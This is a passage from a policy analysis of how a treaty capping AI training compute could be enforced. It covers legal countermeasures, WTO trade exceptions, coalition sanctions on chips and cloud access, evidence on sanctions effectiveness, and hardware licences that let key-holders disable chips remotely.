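Countermeasures must also be reversible as far as possible. A state can resume flights or unfreeze a bank account, but it cannot undo the destruction of a data centre, and the International Law Commission notes that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. Article 50 rules out the threat or use of force in any case. It also protects fundamental human rights, so a coalition that cut off a violator's cloud services would need to consider the hospitals that use them. The same article protects the safety of diplomats and any procedure the two states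 have agreed for settling the dispute.

Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must ask the violator to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. If waiting would defeat its rights, it may take urgent measures before the announcement and the offer, but it must still ask for compliance first. The commentary's example is a government that empties its foreign bank accounts as soon as it learns of the planned countermeasures. Stopping a shipment of chips that is about to leave port would fit the same exception.

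The measures must end once the state in breach has complied, but compliance may be hard to establish in an AI case. A prohibited training run can finish within days, and the government still has the model afterwards. Reparation begins with restoring the earlier situation, so the injured state could reasonably continue its measures until the model is deleted. Because nobody can reliably prove deletion, measures meant to be temporary might continue indefinitely.

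### Parties that the breach did not injure

If a tribunal decided that a breach did not injure every Party, most Parties would depend on Article 54, which preserves the right of states with a collective interest to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. An earlier draft would have expressly allowed some countermeasures, but governments objected, and the commission chose wording that supporters and opponents could both accept. The commission described state practice on such countermeasures as "limited and rather embryonic".

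Supporters argue that without collective countermeasures, some of the gravest breaches would go unanswered. A government that kills its own citizens injures no other state individually, and a small victim of aggression may have nothing to withhold from the aggressor. In October 1978, the US Congress imposed a trade embargo on Idi Amin's Uganda over mass killings, although Uganda had done the United States no comparable harm.

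Opponents fear that powerful states would appoint themselves to enforce whatever rules they liked. The International Law Commission warned that countermeasures are open to abuse and that inequality between states makes this worse. Also, if forty governments each impose a measure that would be proportionate on its own, the total may be far out of proportion, and no single government is responsible for it.

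Practice has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and other states immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, though Russia had attacked none of them. This is probably the largest example, but its legal meaning is uncertain. These governments have seldom described the freeze as a countermeasure, and some lawyers think it broke no obligation, in which case it was only retorsion. The EU has also been wary of spending the frozen reserves. In December 2025 its leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets after Belgium, which holds most of the reserves, resisted a loan based on them.

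Governments have been more explicit in statements about cyberattacks. Estonia endorsed collective countermeasures in 2019, and Ireland and Costa Rica did so in 2023. France rejected them in 2019, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not see enough state practice to conclude that the law permits them. Many non-Western governments object to the whole approach, and the UN General Assembly regularly condemns "unilateral coercive measures" by large majorities.

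Recent court decisions recognise that states can have a legal interest in a breach that does not injure them, but not that they may take countermeasures in response. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia bring a genocide case against Myanmar, although The Gambia was not itself a victim. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court held that states owe their duties to protect the climate to all other states. It said that uninjured states can demand an end to a breach, guarantees that it will not recur and reparation for those harmed, but it did not add a right to take countermeasures.

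The legal case for collective countermeasures is credible but unsettled, and it is strongest for aggression and mass killing. A government that used it to justify punishing a state for exceeding a compute limit would be extending it considerably.

### One forbidden training run and two other Parties

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 operations but has no enforcement clause. State A hosts a run ten times that size. State B is A's military rival, and state C is a distant Party with no large data centres.

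| Response | B, the rival | C, the distant Party |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End voluntary aid or sales it never promised | Lawful | Lawful |
| Demand that A stop and repair the harm | Yes, as an injured state | Yes, at least under Article 48 |
| Suspend the benefits A enjoys under the treaty | Yes, if specially affected | Only if the breach radically changes every Party's position |
| Freeze A's state assets or suspend another treaty | Yes, as a countermeasure | Disputed, unless the breach injures every Party |
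| Destroy the data centre | Not as a countermeasure | Not as a countermeasure |

B has a good claim to be specially affected because A could use the model against it. B would first have to demand that A halt the run. If the matter was urgent, B could then withhold a shipment of chips promised under a bilateral agreement before giving formal notice and offering talks. If A still refused, B could suspend scientific cooperation and freeze the accounts of A's government. Companies in C that lost business with A could not normally complain. But if B had promised C free passage for goods through B's ports, B would still have to allow it, because A's breach excuses B only from its obligations to A.

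C's rights depend on what makes the run dangerous. If the main danger is that A gains a military advantage, C is a bystander. If A might lose control of the system, C is as exposed as B and has a much stronger claim to be injured. A tribunal would have to take a position on a scientific dispute before it could decide whether C may freeze a bank account. If it ruled against C, the freeze would be unlawful, and A could take countermeasures in return.

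If the treaty is interdependent, C could also suspend the cap for itself. C has no data centres, so it would gain nothing directly, but it could invite companies to build them on its territory, and a right meant to protect C would then help the next violator.

This assumes that A is responsible for the run. If a company did the training, the others would have to show that A broke its own duty to prevent it. Autonomous AI agents may complicate attribution further. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states deploy agents built to refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty, and argues that the law should attribute these agents' actions to the state that deploys them. Without such a rule, A could claim that its agents had acted on their own.

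### What a clause agreed in advance would add

The Parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the response when they write the treaty. CIL's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) lists consent separately from countermeasures among the circumstances that make an otherwise wrongful act lawful. If A has agreed that the other Parties may freeze certain assets after a finding of breach, C can lawfully freeze them after such a finding, even if C is not injured and the law does not permit collective countermeasures. A's consent cannot override peremptory rules such as the prohibition of aggression.

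A useful clause would state that a breach of the cap injures every Party. It would list the benefits to be suspended, specify who must first establish the facts, and set out what the state in breach must do to regain them. It should also list what no Party may suspend, above all the cap, inspections and the channel for reporting incidents. The treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so the drafters can remove the other Parties' right to respond to a forbidden training run with one of their own.

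Such a list could backfire if a court read it as complete. EU law bars member states from taking countermeasures against each other because the EU treaties have their own enforcement system. If an AI treaty listed only a few weak penalties and was read the same way, its Parties would be worse off than if it had listed none. The drafters could avoid this by stating that the general law still applies.

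They would also have to guard against false accusations made to save money. Under some proposals, the leading AI states would share benefits with states that accept limits. *Treaty-Following AI* lists the continued enforcement of these promises as one of the main obstacles to an agreement. A leading state that no longer wanted to pay could accuse a poorer Party of a small breach and suspend its share. An independent finding of fact would protect the poorer Party, as would a rule that it can lose only minor benefits for a minor breach.

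Drafting the rules may be easier than finding the will to adopt them. In the Sonntagsblatt interview *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*, the Freiburg law professor says that lawyers can turn agreed red lines into fairly watertight rules, but that the will to regulate is missing. She also wants rules on liability, since it is unclear whether the company, the state or both would pay if a model caused massive harm across borders. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat technology executives' warnings as a reason for urgent international legal work.

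### Syria's loss of voting rights

The Chemical Weapons Convention has included a procedure for responding to breaches since it took effect. Under Article XII, the Executive Council may ask a state to correct a breach by a deadline. If the state does not, the Conference of all members may restrict or suspend its rights and privileges under the treaty. In cases of serious damage to the treaty's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures to the members.

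In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites involved. Syria did not, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office in the organisation. It was the first time the organisation had used this power.

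Syria kept all its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors. This is a better design than a suspension under Article 60, which would have released other states from obligations towards Syria and weakened the treaty's authority over the case. The vote also needed only two thirds of the votes cast for or against, so opposition from Russia and Iran could not block it.

The penalty had little effect on Syrian conduct, and the government did not complete the steps that would have restored its vote. Losing a vote matters little to a government that is usually outvoted. In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members prevent transfers to Syria of certain chemicals and equipment. Serious cooperation began only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities invited inspectors in. The suspension mainly put a formal finding on record and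 gave members a basis for the later measures.

Membership rights in an AI agreement, such as a seat on a council that approves large training runs or access to shared models and chips, could be worth more to a government than Syria's vote in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was to Assad. But the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attack, and the threat of losing its seat afterwards would not deter a violator that expects to finish its project within weeks.

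### Trade restrictions and the security exception

Most of the likely measures against A involve trade, and most states are members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's rules on goods generally forbid members from banning exports to one another or singling out one member for worse treatment. A ban on chip exports to A would break both rules unless an exception applied.

The coalition could not justify the ban merely by calling it a countermeasure. If one member breaks WTO rules, another must obtain the organisation's authorisation before it retaliates. That procedure does not cover breaches of other treaties, but the WTO has not readily accepted countermeasures against those either. In 2006 its Appellate Body rejected Mexico's argument that a tax on soft drinks was justified as a way to make the United States honour the North American trade pact.

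The security exception in Article XXI offers a better route. It lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade that supplies a military establishment and war "or other emergency in international relations". A run on a military base might fall under the first of these even without an emergency.

The United States has long argued that each government alone decides whether the security exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel disagreed, in a case about Russian limits on Ukrainian transit. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists, and that the measure must be at least plausibly connected to it. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine plainly met the test. In 2020 another panel found that Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a company pirating Qatari sports broadcasts had no such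 connection to the crisis between the two states.

By that standard, B could defend a ban on chips during a confrontation over A's secret project, but a tariff on A's cheese would be harder to justify. C would have to explain which of its own essential interests was at stake, and it could readily do so if every Party had declared in the treaty that a breach threatens its security. A Security Council order would also justify trade restrictions, because Article XXI separately protects action that members take under the UN Charter to preserve peace.

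If A challenged the ban before a WTO panel and won, it might still get no remedy. The Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear appeals since December 2019, so the losing government can file an appeal that nobody will decide. The United States did this after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs in December 2022. Also in December 2022, China filed a complaint about American export controls on advanced chips, and the United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to review.

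This helps an AI coalition in the short run, but A could use the same gap to impose its own restrictions. A WTO waiver would be more orderly. In 2003 the WTO granted one to members that banned trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to stop diamonds from financing wars. A coalition could seek a similar waiver for AI chips before any breach occurs. WTO rules require three quarters of members to support a waiver, and in practice members look for consensus, so the coalition would have to ask while its most likely target still had no reason to object.

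## Coalition sanctions on chips, tools and market access

A waiver for AI chips would help only if the coalition controlled enough of the supply to hurt a violator. Coalition sanctions are economic or technical restrictions that several states impose together on a target. They could cover chipmaking machines, chips, rented computing power, AI models and the markets where the violator's companies sell. Some would mostly make the state poorer, while others would be a form of denial because they would leave it with less computing power for its next training run.

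### What a coalition could withhold

Only a very small number of companies work at some stages of the supply chain for accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Foundries use these machines to make processors that other companies design. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory then go beside each processor so that data reaches it fast enough.

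| Item | Who controls it | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with optics from Zeiss (Germany) | Years, since installed machines keep working while spare parts last |
| Advanced chip manufacture | Mostly TSMC (Taiwan), also Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (United States) | Months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Months, or longer with a stockpile |
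| Finished accelerators | Mainly Nvidia, AMD and Google (United States); Huawei supplies China | Months, and only by slowing growth |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States), and data-centre companies in many countries | Hours or days |
| The most capable models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (United States) | Minutes or hours |

Sanctions on the items that are hardest to replace also take the longest to do damage. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Chinese foundries have made fairly advanced chips with older machines, but at a higher cost. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. By contrast, a company that loses access to an American model can switch to a Chinese one the same day, because several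 Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download.

Relatively few governments would have to agree to such sanctions. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, suggests that the Netherlands could refuse to export lithography machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan chipmaking materials. Taiwan is not a member of the UN and China would object to it as a Party to any treaty, so a worldwide AI agreement might depend on export controls by a government that cannot sign it.

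Existing computing power is even more concentrated. The United States holds roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Counted by company, American firms hold about 70 per cent and Chinese firms about 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. On either estimate, a coalition without the United States would have little computing power to withhold, though its European and Asian members could still withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips.

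A company at a chokepoint can also be deceived about who its customer is. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described such a case in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). Huawei was barred from using TSMC, but it placed orders through other companies and obtained more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in its AI chips. Deceiving a foundry once can therefore provide more computing power than years of smuggling finished chips in suitcases.

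### Stocks and flows

Trade restrictions reduce the flow of new chips into a country but don't remove the chips already there. Suppose a state imports 200,000 accelerators a year and makes the equivalent of another 40,000. After it breaks the treaty, the coalition cuts its imports by 90 per cent, and smugglers bring in 15,000 a year. The state still adds 20,000 + 15,000 + 40,000 = 75,000 chips a year to its existing stock.

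If it owned 500,000 at the start and none wore out, the effect would build up slowly:

| Years after the breach | Chips without sanctions | Chips with sanctions | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 740,000 | 575,000 | 22% |
| 3 | 1,220,000 | 725,000 | 41% |
| 5 | 1,700,000 | 875,000 | 49% |

Chips fail and become obsolete. If the state retired 10 per cent of its stock each year, it would lose 50,000 chips in the first year but gain 75,000, so its stock would still grow. To make the stock shrink at once, the coalition would have to cut the inflow below 50,000. Home production provides 40,000. Stopping all smuggling would reduce the inflow only to 60,000, so the coalition would also have to restrict the memory and machine parts that the state's own factories need.

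These sanctions would not stop a state from using the chips it already has. At the rate assumed earlier, 500,000 H100s could in theory perform 10^24 operations, the MIRI draft's limit, in about 83 minutes, and a run a hundred times larger would take under six days. A real project would need longer because linking so many chips is hard, but export controls imposed after the breach would still come too late to prevent such a run. They could limit the size of later runs and the number of copies of a finished model that the state could operate.

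Unlike chips that have been sold, rented chips stay outside the territory of the state using them. If a state rents a quarter of its computing power from data centres abroad, ending the rentals removes that quarter within hours. This gives a coalition a reason to rent chips rather than sell them, at least to a Party it does not fully trust.

### American export controls in late 2026

The most useful evidence about chip restrictions comes from American controls on China. These controls show how much a restriction can block, but because China never agreed to limit its AI, they show little about whether a restriction would bring a treaty violator back into compliance.

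The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that Washington has expanded the controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022. In December 2024 Washington added high-bandwidth memory and two new foreign direct product rules, according to another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs. Under such rules, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. For example, a memory chip made in South Korea can need an American licence if it was made with American tools.

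A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed part of the system by moving certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold to customers for use in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A coalition could use a similar cap to apply pressure gradually, lowering it from 50 per cent to 25 and then to zero as a violator ignored successive demands.

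The export controls covered shipments of chips but not their use, which left a large gap. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could rent them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

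A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The supplier is presumed to know this if the data centre will not disclose enough about its customers, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". Because those restrictions would cut off only future chips, they are less of a threat to a centre that needs no more.

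"Large amounts" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. That equals about 750 H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At the rate used earlier, 750 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 39 days. The threshold may be reasonable for slowing a rival's largest projects, but a coalition enforcing the MIRI draft's limit would need a much lower one.

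Smuggling is hard to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The low end would be enough for one hidden cluster like the one on the military base described earlier, and the median would be enough for fourteen.

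Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, shows why the range is so wide. The Tech Portal reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China. At the H100 price cited earlier, that would buy about 150,000 chips, though newer models cost more. An outsider cannot tell from the sales figures whether those chips are in China or in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, which was legal for much of this time.

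The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). But the department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. In terms of the deterrence condition, the United States had a fairly good chance of detecting a problem but a lower chance of acting on it.

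Chinese production may now matter more than smuggling. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Meeting that target would mean producing over four times the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024, although each 910C is weaker than an H100. Better customs checks would not affect this output, but restrictions on memory and machine parts could.

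### Withholding a model

In June 2026 the United States used export controls to cut foreigners off from two AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived on 12 June. The order barred every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its other models available. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

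The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, though the letter gave no details. The order did not punish a state, but it shows how quickly a government can withdraw a model and how easily it can restore one, which suits a measure meant to end when the target complies.

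It also shows how poorly targeted such a measure can be. A company may know a customer's billing country but usually not the nationality of the person typing. Models are also built into other companies' software, through which users in the target state may reach them. A coalition could instead block accounts by country and corporate ownership, as the November rule does for data centres. This would spare most innocent users but let the target's government work through foreign front companies.

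The effect on a violator would probably be small unless other suppliers joined in. Anthropic argued that other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government. A state building its own superintelligence presumably also has capable models of its own. Withholding foreign models would mostly hurt its ordinary businesses, which might put some pressure on its government but would not stop the project.

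### How often sanctions have worked

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, is the standard collection of sanctions cases since the First World War. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning states wanted, and on the same scale for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. In the third edition (2007, with Barbara Oegg), 34 per cent of 204 cases succeeded. About half the attempts to win a modest change of policy succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of attempts to weaken a state's military. Stopping a secret AI project on an army base would surely be among the harder cases.

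Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. By his count, force or the threat of it had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had conceded, six were ordinary trade disputes and three were unclear. That left a success rate of about 4 per cent. Elliott replied that Pape gave sanctions no credit when they worked together with force. An AI coalition would have less reason to care whether sanctions or force deserved the credit, but if Pape is right about those 18 cases, it should not expect sanctions to stop a determined state without a stronger threat behind them.

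Daniel Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000) used data from Hufbauer and his colleagues and found that coalitions without the backing of an international organisation did worse than single states. Members agreed on the sanctions and then went back to trading with the target. Cooperation helped when an organisation held members to their promises. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan (2009) used a newer data set of 888 sanctions threatened or imposed from 1971 to 2000 and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. The larger sample includes many lower-stakes trade disputes, which may partly explain why the findings differ. Neither result supports improvising a coalition after the breach.

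These success rates leave out states that were deterred by the threat of sanctions, a problem Downs also noted with counts of punishments. Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), studied nuclear programmes from 1950 to 2000. After American laws passed in the late 1970s made sanctions against would-be nuclear powers credible, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security became less likely to start a weapons programme. The states that started one anyway were mostly isolated and had little to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

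Miller's finding is encouraging for an AI treaty with many middle-sized members, since most of them depend on foreign chips and have no large training programme to defend. It is much less so for the United States and China, which started their programmes long ago. The finding also exposes a weakness in the current controls. A state that already cannot buy advanced chips has nothing to lose from a threat to withhold them and a strong reason to learn to make its own. A coalition that wanted more leverage would sell or rent chips to states that comply and threaten to stop if they broke the rules.

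States outside the coalition can profit by supplying what its members stop selling. Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) examines American sanctions since 1950 and finds that commercial middlemen in friendly countries do much of the damage to them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), an American security partner, became a major route for goods to Iran. Its alliance with the United States made this trade safer, because Washington was reluctant to punish a partner over it. Southeast Asian data centres that rent American chips to Chinese companies fit this pattern, even where the rentals are legal. Under American chip rules, most licence applications for the UAE now carry a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500.

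### Shutting a state out of the market

A coalition can also restrict imports. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international AI organisation that would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and certify each jurisdiction that met them. It would assess governments' laws and supervision, while national regulators would oversee individual companies. Member states would pass laws banning imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also stop exporting specialised chips there. A company with a careless regulator would lose foreign customers, which would give it a reason to lobby its government for stricter rules.

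Trager's 2026 article adapts this plan for a time when the United States and China seem unlikely to sign a binding treaty soon. Trager argues that a summit declaration could create the standards body within months. The body would read each state's published laws and collect data from computing power suppliers and leading developers, without sending inspectors into companies. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or require strict supervision when AI systems develop their successors. He expects Beijing and Washington to join, especially if their trading partners do.

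Reading published laws is inexpensive and unintrusive, but it can only detect missing laws or institutions, such as a regulator that was never set up. A government with excellent laws and a secret laboratory would keep its certificate until the laboratory showed up in the data on computing power, and the government would have every reason to keep it out of those data.

Bans on goods would also be hard to apply product by product, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified AI system helped to design a car. Certifying whole jurisdictions avoids this problem for goods that come from one country. For a product with parts from many countries, the ban needs either elaborate paperwork or a simpler rule that will block some innocent exporters.

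Both versions of the proposal borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of governments that sets standards against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. According to Trager, it now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. FATF puts states that have promised to fix their weaknesses on a grey list and states with the most serious failings on a blacklist. Members must require extra checks on transactions with blacklisted states. Banks do much of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face enormous fines and lose its access to dollar payments, so it often prefers to stop doing business in a listed country.

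Studies disagree about how much the grey list affects financial flows. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, compared 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that a listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a smaller effect in interbank payment messages, a fall of up to 10 per cent in the number of payments a listed country received. Svetlana Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect on bank flows. The largest estimate deserves some caution, because a government that supervises banks badly enough to be listed may lose investors for other reasons.

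Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) gives better evidence of how governments respond. It found that listed states passed laws against terrorist financing faster than others, and that the pressure worked best on states closely tied to international markets. Improvement still took years. Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, and the UAE from 2022 to 2024. This may be fast enough for a country that needs to write a law and hire regulators.

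The FATF has also been gentler with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist the country then, despite Ukraine's request. The FATF's members decide by consensus, and many of them still traded with Russia. An AI standards body with the United States and China as members would face the same reluctance.

Another reason an AI certificate might be weaker than a grey-listing is that many companies can still operate without foreign AI products. Almost every international business needs banks, and most banks need dollars, so the threat of financial exclusion reaches nearly everyone. The closest equivalent to a bank that fears losing access to dollars is a cloud company that fears losing its next delivery of chips, and the American rule of November 2026 already relies on this fear.

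### Keeping a coalition together

States that control a chokepoint often lose the most by using it. In the first half of 2024, Chinese customers bought about half, by value, of the lithography machines ASML sold. An order to stop these sales would cost the Netherlands far more than it would cost a member with no chip industry.

Suppose three states each gain 4 from the pressure that a sanction puts on a violator. Imposing it costs the state with the lithography company 6 and the others 1 each. The group gains 12 and loses 8, but the lithography state loses 2 overall and refuses. The sanction is worthless unless it covers that state's machines. If each of the others pays the lithography state 1.25, it gains 0.5 overall and they each keep 1.75. Unlike the ten members in the earlier example of free-riding, this state cannot leave the work to the rest, because nobody else makes the machines.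 This also lets it demand a higher payment.

Governments have shared such costs before. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a group led by the United States raised money for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which lost trade and workers' earnings because of the crisis. An AI coalition could agree in advance on how to compensate members, for instance by paying a fixed share of lost sales from a common fund. Members with spare chips could contribute computing time instead, which the Netherlands or Malaysia might value more than cash.

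Instead of paying reluctant states, a coalition can threaten them with secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies or governments for dealing with the target. Under the November rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting their imports, and it could put foreign offenders on the Entity List, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. One Senate bill would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers, ETV Bharat reports.

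Such threats can produce cooperation. In the same month as the new rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Such threats can also split an alliance. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to help build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy, which had never agreed to that policy, told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington dropped the restrictions within five months. A treaty that defined the breach and the penalty in advance would give third countries less reason to feel that another country's foreign policy was being forced on them.

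Exemptions that depend on cooperation can keep members in a sanctions coalition. Under a 2011 American law on Iranian oil, foreign banks escaped penalties if their country significantly reduced its purchases, and the US government reviewed each exemption every 180 days. Together with a European embargo, the law helped to cut Iran's crude exports by more than half between 2011 and 2013. Buyers such as India and South Korea could reduce their imports gradually, without having to choose between defying the United States and shutting their refineries.

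The November rule lets exporters send chips without a licence to American-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil if they report the shipments, but chips sent to those companies' local competitors need a licence. There may be a security argument for this, since Washington can supervise American companies more easily. But a Malaysian company will notice that a measure against China also helps its American rivals, and a coalition that treated its members this way would have trouble keeping them.

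A target can also punish countries for belonging to the coalition. China produces most of the world's rare earths and controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In November 2026 its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures over the latest American curbs, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. A coalition would need to stockpile these materials before a dispute with China began and share them with the members that China singled out.

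Sanctions can change a government's behaviour only if it believes that complying will end them. The present controls give China little reason to believe this. Squire Patton Boggs summarises the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and weakening its chip industry, and China could satisfy that aim only by staying behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to obtain limits that bind both sides.

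Washington has also traded export controls for concessions on other issues. During a trade truce with China in November 2025, it suspended for one year a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that the truce now runs until 10 January 2027 and that Trump has suggested the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. If a coalition's leader might lift a penalty in return for soybean purchases, the violator can wait for a better offer, and other members will hesitate to give up sales that the leader may soon resume.

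A treaty would therefore have to separate the penalty for a breach from restrictions that its members maintain for other reasons. It could list the steps that end the penalty, such as admitting inspectors, shutting down the forbidden cluster and accounting for its chips, and let the technical body certify each one. The coalition could restore access to models and rented computing power first, because it can withdraw that access within hours. It should restore the supply of chips and lithography machines last, since a state that received them and then cheated again would keep them.

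## Disabling chips remotely as a penalty

A coalition could resume selling chips to a former violator with less risk if it could still switch them off after delivery. A hardware licence would make this possible, because a licensed chip runs only while it holds a recent authorisation. Other governments must act to impose ordinary sanctions, but they could disable licensed chips simply by not renewing the authorisation.

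Enforcement would still be political, because somebody has to hold the keys and decline to sign. But a treaty could oblige the key-holders to stop signing as soon as the coalition's technical body records a breach, so nobody would have to propose a penalty or collect votes for one. A government also gives up much less by refusing to sign than by halting exports, which should raise c, the chance that the coalition acts.

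### How a chip licence works

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides a licensing system into three parts. The licence states how much work a chip may do, a meter counts the work, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance is used up. Intel already sells a similar system, On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of their processors.

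The most detailed design for AI chips comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. He would scatter thousands of small security circuits across each chip. With several states holding keys, the cycle would run as follows:

1. Each circuit generates a random number, and the data centre's operator sends it to the key-holders.
2. A key-holder that considers the owner in good standing signs the number with its private key.
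3. The operator returns the signatures. The circuit checks them against public keys built into the chip and, if enough are valid, adds to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with every operation the circuit controls. At zero, the circuit stops doing its share of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugs a chip disables it.

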